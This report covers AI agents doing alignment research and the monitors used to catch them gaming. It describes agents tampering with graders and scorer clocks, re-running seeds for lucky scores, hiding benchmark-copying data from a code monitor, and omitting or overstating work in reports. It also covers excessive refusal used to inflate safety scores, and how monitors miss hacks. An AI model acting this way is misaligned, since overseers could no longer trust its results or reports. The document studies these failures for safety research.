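| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
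| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
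| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

In the winning method for deception, the agent trained the target model to give its own plain answer even when the prompt encouraged a false one. For example, the model would say that Canberra is the capital of Australia if asked plainly, but it might give a false answer if the user offered $200 to hear what they wanted, or asked it to continue a passage that named Sydney. The agent also included matching passages with true statements, which the model had to continue normally, so that it didn't learn to contradict everything. The best human proposal for deception used the same basic idea.

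Each figure in the table is the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so luck probably inflates it somewhat. The held-out benchmarks are better evidence. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had not worked on. The gains held when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Some held-out benchmarks closely resembled the ones used in the search. The power-seeking test used different games from the same collection, and the privacy test used a different regulation from the same benchmark. The researchers also chose held-out tests that involve the same mechanism as the originals. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not work for the other. Doing well on a held-out deception test therefore doesn't show that a model has become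 honest in general.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, was a more independent test because it shared no scenarios or format with the benchmarks. One language model invents a situation meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers chose which of the leading methods to audit by their held-out scores, but they did not use Petri scores to select any methods. The agents' methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so any blind spot in that model could have affected both the scenarios and the ratings.

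The audits suggest that methods with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how well they work. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 79% of the benchmark gap and lowered the audit rating from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap but lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way.

Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing safer conversations. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got an audit rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner. One near the bottom got 8.1, worse than the untrained model, despite slight improvements on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they offer other explanations, such as a limit on how much safe behaviour a small model can learn in half an hour of training.

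In a separate run, they accepted only methods that a language model judged to be novel. On sycophancy, the best of these methods scored 34%, higher than the 26% in the table, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the novel method scored 41%, the same as the original, but was far safer in the audit. These are single runs, but they give little reason to choose between good methods on benchmark score alone.

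### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

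This comparison favours the agents, which could revise their methods after every score. The people submitted an idea and got no feedback, so if it failed the capability check, it scored zero and they couldn't fix it. The average of 6.4 hours also includes failures where every human idea scored zero, so the agents only had to find one acceptable method that scored above zero. On the four failures where an accepted human idea scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

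A chart in Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' lead over the humans look larger than it was. It compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the humans, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. The announcement also compares the best method from each side, and there the agents' advantage is 20%.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. The costs support this division, since running an agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference over 30 runs, though these agents could drop the idea if another worked better.

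### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

In most of the study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want a current model to align its more capable successor. To try this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

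This is weaker evidence than the held-out results because Petri both guided the search and produced the final score. The solution that scores best out of 50 on one audit will probably score somewhat worse on a new one. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour again.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That figure seems to compare the number of training examples, and the production procedure must address far more than ten failures. Still, the trial suggests that a weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one, at least when it has a good way to measure the problem.

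### Damage that passed the capability check

According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix doesn't support this. All ten models passed the capability check even though their scores on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, fell. The drops were 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

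They passed because the check could detect only large drops. The researchers used 200 IFEval prompts. For a model that succeeds on 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.8 points in each direction. Suppose training reduces its score to 50%:

- Before training: 53.2% to 66.8%
- After training: 43.1% to 56.9%

The model passes because the intervals overlap. It would fail only if it lost more than 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, and they say it rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

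A drop can be real even when the intervals overlap. In this example, a standard test of the difference between two scores would detect a drop of about 9.7 points. Scores also fell for all ten failures, which would happen only once in 1,024 times if training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall. This calculation is rough because the tests used the same prompts and some failures shared a target model, but it seems very likely that the fixes made the models worse at following instructions.

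A larger set of prompts would make the check more sensitive, although halving the smallest detectable drop takes about four times as many prompts. The check would still cover only three abilities. The fix for reward hacking has the highest score in the table, but it also lowered its model's school maths score by 10 points. Nobody measured how the fixes affected other abilities, such as writing or programming.

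### Shortcuts and failures that benchmarks miss

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety problems at once. To guard against excessive refusal, they rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The highest-scoring version got 48% but was rejected for refusing too much, and the best accepted version got 22%. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Using the geometric mean would not have prevented agents from raising scores this way, because refusing more can improve every safety score at once.

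The experiment also needed other checks. A judge may rate a model as harmless when it produces gibberish, and a model that realises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. The researchers added checks for both, but they had to think of each shortcut before they could block it.

Using several benchmarks seems to help. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Of the other two benchmarks in the main study's search, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). It still closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the method worked generally.

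The researchers found much the same on jailbreaks, where three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark. On three benchmarks that a team had not worked on, its winning method barely changed the average score, with one score rising and two falling.

People still have to choose the benchmarks and check their quality. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark to make sure the labels were correct. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time.

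Benchmarks cannot reveal a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that the study did not cover political bias, for example, and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a failure into a realistic test, but someone would have to discover the failure first.

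## Detecting gaming by reading what the agent did

Locked scorers and broader benchmarks don't prevent all gaming, so researchers also look for evidence of it in the agent's work. The checks range from looking at the score, which takes almost no effort, to reading the whole trajectory, which can take a person more than a working day. The quicker checks catch only certain kinds of gaming, and even a full reading can miss a hack that looks like ordinary research.

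### Scores, files and repeat runs

An implausible score is the easiest warning sign to check. METR (2025) relied partly on odd scores to build MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, labelled for reward hacking and other behaviour that distorts evaluations. METR also searched the runs for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "patch", and people read every suspected hack before it went into the collection.

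A reviewer who looks only at scores can miss a hack that brings a believable gain, such as the five recovered labels in Anthropic's April study. The reviewer may also suspect honest work, because a real breakthrough can look implausible at first. Some faults have no predictable effect on the score. When Li and colleagues had an agent build a benchmark, it cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was the homepage of a school of public health. A language model that reviewed the benchmark's files detected the mismatch.

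File records can prove that an agent edited the scorer or opened an answer file, whatever the agent wrote about it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made such records easy to interpret by planting opportunities to hack. They gave agents text games such as Wordle and a set of files, one of which contained the solution. A fixed rule counted a hack whenever an agent opened the solution file. Across 12 models, agents opened it in 12.7% of runs on average. Grok 4.1 Fast opened it in 56.3% of runs, and three models never did.

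A rule like this needs no judge, but it detects only the hacks that its designers planted. File records are also little help in finding hacks in the agent's own code, because the agent is supposed to change those files. If it writes a program that marks the most common answer as correct, the records show only a normal edit, and someone has to understand the code to see what is wrong with it.

Researchers can also repeat the work on a system that the agent can't touch and compare the results. The separate scoring program in Anthropic's August study kept agents from making up a score. But to expose a lucky seed, researchers have to train a new model with the same method, which takes as much computation as the original training. Each method in the August study trained for about half an hour, so repeating all 1,601 once would take about 800 hours on one graphics processor. Repeating the ten winners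 with three seeds each would take 15 hours.

Small differences between the scores of the original run and a repeat run prove little. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, two runs without gaming will differ by more than two points about 16% of the time. A repeat run also can't expose a trick that works every time, such as counting matching answers.

### What agents write and what they admit

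Language models usually write out some reasoning as they work, and it can be candid. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming-contest problems. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer "will believe every submission is correct".

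The reasoning can also contradict what an agent tells its user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but its reasoning showed that it had deleted a failing test.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

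Losing the reasoning may matter less for detecting reward hacking than for detecting some other kinds of misbehaviour. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, they detected reward hacking about as well as before but were worse at detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands, while a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. The comparison is weak because few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning. But it fits the research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), which suggests that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

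Some gaming by research agents can be detected only from the agent's reasoning or its later report. For example, an agent uses the same command to re-run a model whether it wants to measure the noise or hopes for a lucky score. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence if developers train the agent against a monitor that reads it.

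Asking the agent whether it cheated is quick, but someone still has to check the answer. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some named the action but said the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood them. A reviewer can follow up on a confession, but a denial is very weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

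To make these answers more reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to report its own violations of the company's safety policy, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. In a quarter of the training, GPT-5 did a task and then reported whether it had complied, and OpenAI trained it on the report instead of the task. This might reduce lying, but a model can't report a violation that it doesn't recognise as one.

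### Monitors that read the whole run

The full trajectory contains most of this evidence, but it is usually too long for people to read routinely. In HackBench, Li and colleagues' test of monitors, the median trajectory has over a million characters. If it were ordinary prose, reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 12 hours.

Reviewers therefore use language models as monitors, which can be expensive and unreliable. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR investigated and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, Hall and Thompson report. METR warned that these models were often unreliable and that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Such a monitor could easily accept an agent's justification for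 running an experiment with one more random seed.

In 2025, METR measured how well monitors detect reward hacking, using the MALT runs that people had checked. Each monitor read a run in chunks and rated it from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Reviewers can lower the rating at which they investigate a run, which catches more hacks but also flags more innocent runs. METR allowed its monitors to flag 5% of the innocent runs, because its staff had time to check about that many false alarms. At that false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the hacks.

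The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program changed the scorer's clock so that a minute would register as 0.06 seconds. A comment in its code described this as shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The monitor gave the run a 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR expects better prompts and more capable models to fix many of these failures.

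Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with some of METR's original monitors and several newer models. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' November 2026 news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* credits GPT-5 with catching about 98% of reward hacking, a widely quoted figure that appears to come from Hall and Thompson's study.

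GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor overall, so a better model doesn't explain the rise from 87% to 98%. Chance may explain part of it, because MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and the difference is about 11 runs at most.

Both results probably overstate how well the same monitors would do on research projects. METR's main test compared hacks with entirely benign runs and left out runs with other odd behaviour, which are harder to tell apart from hacks. METR also found its examples through odd scores, keywords and automated screening, so the collection may lack hacks that these methods miss. Two of the newer models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

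### Locating the hack

HackBench gives monitors the harder task of identifying the exact commands that make up a hack. Li and colleagues released it in October 2026 because earlier tests used fairly short runs and a narrow range of hacks, which may have made monitors look better than they are. It contains 169 trajectories from 13 machine-learning research tasks, one of them based on Anthropic's weak-to-strong study.

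Only 41 of the trajectories contain natural hacks. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and their hacks were of only a few types. The researchers therefore added 128 trajectories with artificial hacks. For each, a language model inserted hacking commands into a real run and edited the later outputs to match, for example by showing a higher score if a command would have raised it. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed.

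The median HackBench trajectory has 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the hack, so a monitor that picked a command at random would be right once in 264 attempts. Every trajectory contains a hack, so a monitor asked only whether a run contained one could get a perfect result by always answering yes. Without clean runs, HackBench also can't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

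Locating a hack is also harder because the monitor has to understand how the steps fit together. An agent might load a test file early in a run, rename the data and train on it a hundred commands later. Each step can look harmless, and a vague suspicion isn't enough to identify the steps that make up the hack. But a correct location lets a reviewer start with a few commands instead of a million characters.

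Li and colleagues score the monitors with three measures. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really belong to the hack, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor flagged. F1 combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a hack consists of commands 100 and 180, and a monitor flags commands 100, 150 and 200. One of its three flags is right, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the two hacking commands, so recall is 1/2. F1 is then

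2 × 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

The results below are averages over all the trajectories, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
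| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Claude Opus 5's F1 of 64.9 reflects both missed commands and false flags, so it isn't the share of hacks the model caught. If every hack were a single command, a monitor that always flagged that command plus one innocent one would have a recall of 100, a precision of 50 and an F1 of 66.7. A person could work well with that monitor. A monitor that located two-thirds of the hacks perfectly and missed the rest could get a similar F1 but would be much more dangerous. Claude Opus 5's average recall of 72.6 suggests that it missed a substantial share.

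The benchmark may still overstate how well the monitors detect natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the original runs for candidates, and people then checked what it found, so the collection excludes any natural hack it missed. The artificial hacks avoid this problem, but they may differ from what a capable agent would do on its own.

### The cheating in Anthropic's August study

Chen and colleagues ran a monitor over every trajectory after the agents had finished. The monitor split each trajectory into chunks, summarised each chunk and rated it for suspicion from 1 to 5. It then repeatedly summarised the summaries until only one remained. Each trajectory received the highest rating of any of its chunks, and 4 or above counted as a cheating attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged trajectory in full to confirm the result.

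Using the highest rating means one bad step is enough to flag a long run, but it also makes false alarms more likely as runs get longer. If a monitor wrongly gave a 4 to one clean chunk in 200, a run of 20 clean chunks would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged, which makes the second reading important.

The process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor that checked code before training. One planned to stress in its write-up that its exercises were generic and did not mirror IFEval, the instruction-following test.

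In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. One agent working on sycophancy noted that putting a user's wrong belief into a question was exactly what the benchmark did, and decided it could defend this as a general technique if it varied the wording enough. The three counts add up to 44 because some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

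Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its alignment failure, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None became a method that the researchers reported, so the damage to the study was small, as far as the monitor could detect.

Nobody knows how many attempts it missed. If it caught 90% of the cheating, the true total is about 43; if it caught half, the total is 78. The researchers say their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and the examples support this, since the agents described their plans in their reasoning. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would leave less evidence.

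Some of the 39 attempts may also deserve a milder name, because the monitor was instructed to count attempts that the agent later abandoned. The count could also be too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the final reviewer. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models from the same company judge each other too leniently.

Stein, Brown and colleagues argue in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one run at a time also miss failures that are visible only across several runs. For example, an agent may score the same method repeatedly. Each attempt may look like a sensible experiment, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone sees that the agent has submitted the same code ten times. A simple program that compares the code of all submissions might catch this better than a sophisticated monitor.

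### How many alarms are real

When cheating is rare, even a good monitor raises more false alarms than correct ones. To illustrate this with the August study's counts, assume that exactly 39 of the 1,601 runs involved cheating, and that a monitor catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Both rates are invented for this example and do not describe Anthropic's monitor.

- Cheating runs flagged: 0.90 × 39 ≈ 35
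- Honest runs flagged: 0.05 × 1,562 ≈ 78
- Total flagged: 35 + 78 = 113
- Cheating runs missed: 39 − 35 = 4

Only 31% of the flagged runs involve cheating, although the monitor judges about 95% of all runs correctly. Changing the assumptions has very uneven effects:

| Cheating runs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Runs flagged | Real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 90% | 5% | 113 | 35 | 4 |
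| 39 | 98% | 5% | 116 | 38 | 1 |
| 39 | 90% | 1% | 51 | 35 | 4 |
| 8 | 90% | 5% | 87 | 7 | 1 |

Raising recall from 90% to 98% finds three more cheats but barely changes the reviewers' workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% more than halves that workload. If agents cheat less often, reviewers spend a larger share of their time on honest runs, which may tempt them to stop reading carefully.

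OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flagged runs would contain misbehaviour. This is roughly what one should expect from a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a monitor would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of runs contained misbehaviour, which is close to the 2.4% in Anthropic's study.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not yet practical where people must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Estimation works because people can correct for the errors if they know the error rates:

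share of cheating runs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 113 of 1,601 runs, or 7.1%, so the estimated share of runs that involved cheating is (0.071 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2.4%. When cheating is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate substantially. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. Researchers would need to check many honest runs to tell those two rates apart.

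Developers could train monitors to make fewer mistakes, but a monitor can learn to game its own score. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question another model and uncover hidden behaviour. With simple rewards for finding something concerning, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations produced better auditors. To keep false alarms low, the training also had to include models with nothing to hide, which made up half of the training in the best version.

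Reviewing the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the cheats the monitor missed. To estimate how many it missed, people have to read some of the runs it passed. If they read 100 of these runs chosen at random and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate among the passed runs was below about 3%. A study of this size could still contain more than 40 undetected cheats, which is more than Anthropic's monitor found.

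## What human judgement adds to automated research

In automated research, people can choose what to measure, suggest methods, check how an agent got its result, and decide what the result shows. Agents seem to need the least help with methods, at least when they have a score to guide them. The other three tasks are harder to hand over, although AI now does parts of each.

### Choosing what to measure

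In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta tested how well an agent can create a benchmark for other agents. In their AutoBenchmark experiment, an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks, each with a reference solution and marking criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 itself and the weaker Muse Glimmer then attempted the tasks. The agent revised the benchmark over ten rounds, using the two models' scores and a language model's review of the benchmark's quality.

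The researchers compared four levels of human feedback:

- With no feedback, the agent chose the subject and the design itself.
- With coarse-grained feedback, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should test.
- With fine-grained feedback, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material.
- With fine-grained feedback during the run as well, a person also looked at the results of a round and told the agent what to do next.

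One of the benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows scores out of 100 on the best accepted version from each run. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 also took the tests, but the agent never saw their results.

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
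|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent's own choice of benchmark) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence (Rebuttal Bench) | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources (Rebuttal Bench) | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction barely changed the scores of Muse Glimmer and Nemotron, but detailed direction roughly halved the scores of Muse Spark and Nemotron. Detailed direction helped a stronger model less on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model proposes research ideas that have already failed. Replacing one sentence of direction with detailed direction lowered Nemotron's score there from 75.4 to 52, but Claude Opus 5's only from 90.7 to 84.4.

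The no-feedback condition was a single run in which the agent picked its own subject, so chance or the choice of subject could explain part of its high scores. The comparison between one sentence of direction and detailed direction is fairer because the agent built the same benchmark in both runs. But the person supplied source material along with the instructions, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

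An agent can lower the scores on a benchmark by making its tasks impossible, so a hard benchmark isn't necessarily a good one. Besides the leaked answers and the missing source described earlier, the reviewer noticed that two tasks used well-known programming mistakes that the models had probably memorised. In the detailed Rebuttal Bench run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the reviewer judged that it failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third version and, three rounds later, reached 43.5 with a benchmark that passed every check. This is good evidence for checking more than the score, but the reviewer was a model, Muse Spark 1.1, so it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be human.

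*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which a coding agent chose a research question and wrote a complete paper with no human research input. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, but they read only the papers, and no panel of experts confirmed that the questions were worth asking. People also had more influence than "no human research input" suggests. While developing the system, Fujimura reworded the short statement of the research area, and the agent's choice of topics shifted markedly at the same time.

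### Suggesting methods

Human suggestions made no clear difference in Anthropic's August study, where agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents working on the same problem a different human idea each, and that didn't help either.

The agents still relied on human ideas, because every run began with a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. An individual researcher's suggestion may have added little because the agents had already read much of the relevant research.

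Human advice did help an agent that had stopped making progress. Meta's agent was building SilentTrain Bench, in which models have to fix bugs that make training worse without causing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and gave one copy of the agent three instructions:

- Give the model a job that takes several hours.
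- Build the task from complete files instead of excerpts.
- Test how the repaired code behaves, using the original bug for comparison.

The instructions covered only how to build the tasks, not what to measure. With them, the agent's best version lowered Muse Spark's score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 without them. Nemotron scored 48.8 with the instructions and 83.8 without them.

The comparison has one run on each side, but its result is compatible with Anthropic's. The August agents got a precise score after every attempt and kept improving, so they could see for themselves which ideas worked. Meta's agent was stuck, and the person who advised it could see why its tasks were too easy.

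### Checking how a result was obtained

An agent's own report can make a weak result look like a success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The researchers used SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, for comparison. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

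On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain was luck from repeating almost identical training runs. After correcting for both, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Fable 5 had also re-run its training, which it said was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the re-runs only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both agents described their new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on earlier work. Owen and Bye think the re-runs were probably reward hacking, because both agents had recognised that re-running would inflate their scores. They are less sure how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

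The reports contained no outright falsehoods, so a reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence could have approved them. Someone had to compare the reports with the runs to find the problem. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

Misreporting was also common in a larger test. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists who had worked on the originals proposed the directions and set the conditions for a good follow-up. An AI model drafted the marking criteria from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents knew the conditions in advance, but none of their 135 papers met them all. An AI judge failed 114 for lack of integrity, most often because the agents claimed work they had not done or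 gave numbers that contradicted the records.

Most of the unsupported numbers don't seem to have come from gaming. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Papers almost never failed the criteria designed to catch overt cheating, such as leaking test data. A wrongly attributed number can mislead readers as badly as an invented one, but the remedy is better record-keeping rather than a more secure scorer.

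Software can do some of this checking. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the remaining numbers were also sound, so a person still had to trace them. The researchers also found that, in a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first, so the figure of 114 failures depends on the judge.

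The strongest evidence that people may soon add little to error-spotting comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), which tested how well AI finds errors in policy evaluations. In early 2025, models found about 30% of them. By July 2026, the best model found 99% in cases with a single error. However, the test used a fixed classification of errors, and finding errors is only part of judging a paper.

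### Deciding what a result shows

A result can be honest and correctly calculated without answering the research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. The graders know the question well, and the agent can't look up their findings.

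The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One covered the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other covered detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and GPU time. They did all the engineering for their experiments without human help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

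The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers were also hard to read, even after the researchers asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly.

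These were research failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that their evidence didn't support and reported negative results. Of 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand, seven had expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise massage their results. A monitor that looked only for cheating would have had no reason to flag either paper.

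AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer, another AI model that saw only the finished paper, never accepted a draft. It pointed out, for example, that six failed statistics do not prove that all others would fail. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

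In this experiment, people contributed mainly by recognising which faults mattered most. The AI reviewer might also be worse than people at recognising good work, but the experiment couldn't test this because neither paper was good. The sample was small, and the human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the problems don't seem specific to one model.

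Real improvements need interpretation too. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about training an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat the training time of the version they started from. Most of their gains came from cutting the number of passes through the data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. Someone who saw only the training times might have assumed that the models had found a new idea.

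### Limits on human review

Expert review takes so long that Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, each of which needed a specialist for days. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study would take one person about 40 working weeks. At the $150 an hour that the study's human researchers earned, the review would cost about $240,000.

People will usually inspect only some methods, most likely those with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to protect the main result, since luck and gaming both push methods up the ranking. But it gives little idea of how often agents cheat, and reviewers can miss a good method that scored badly because of a simple mistake.

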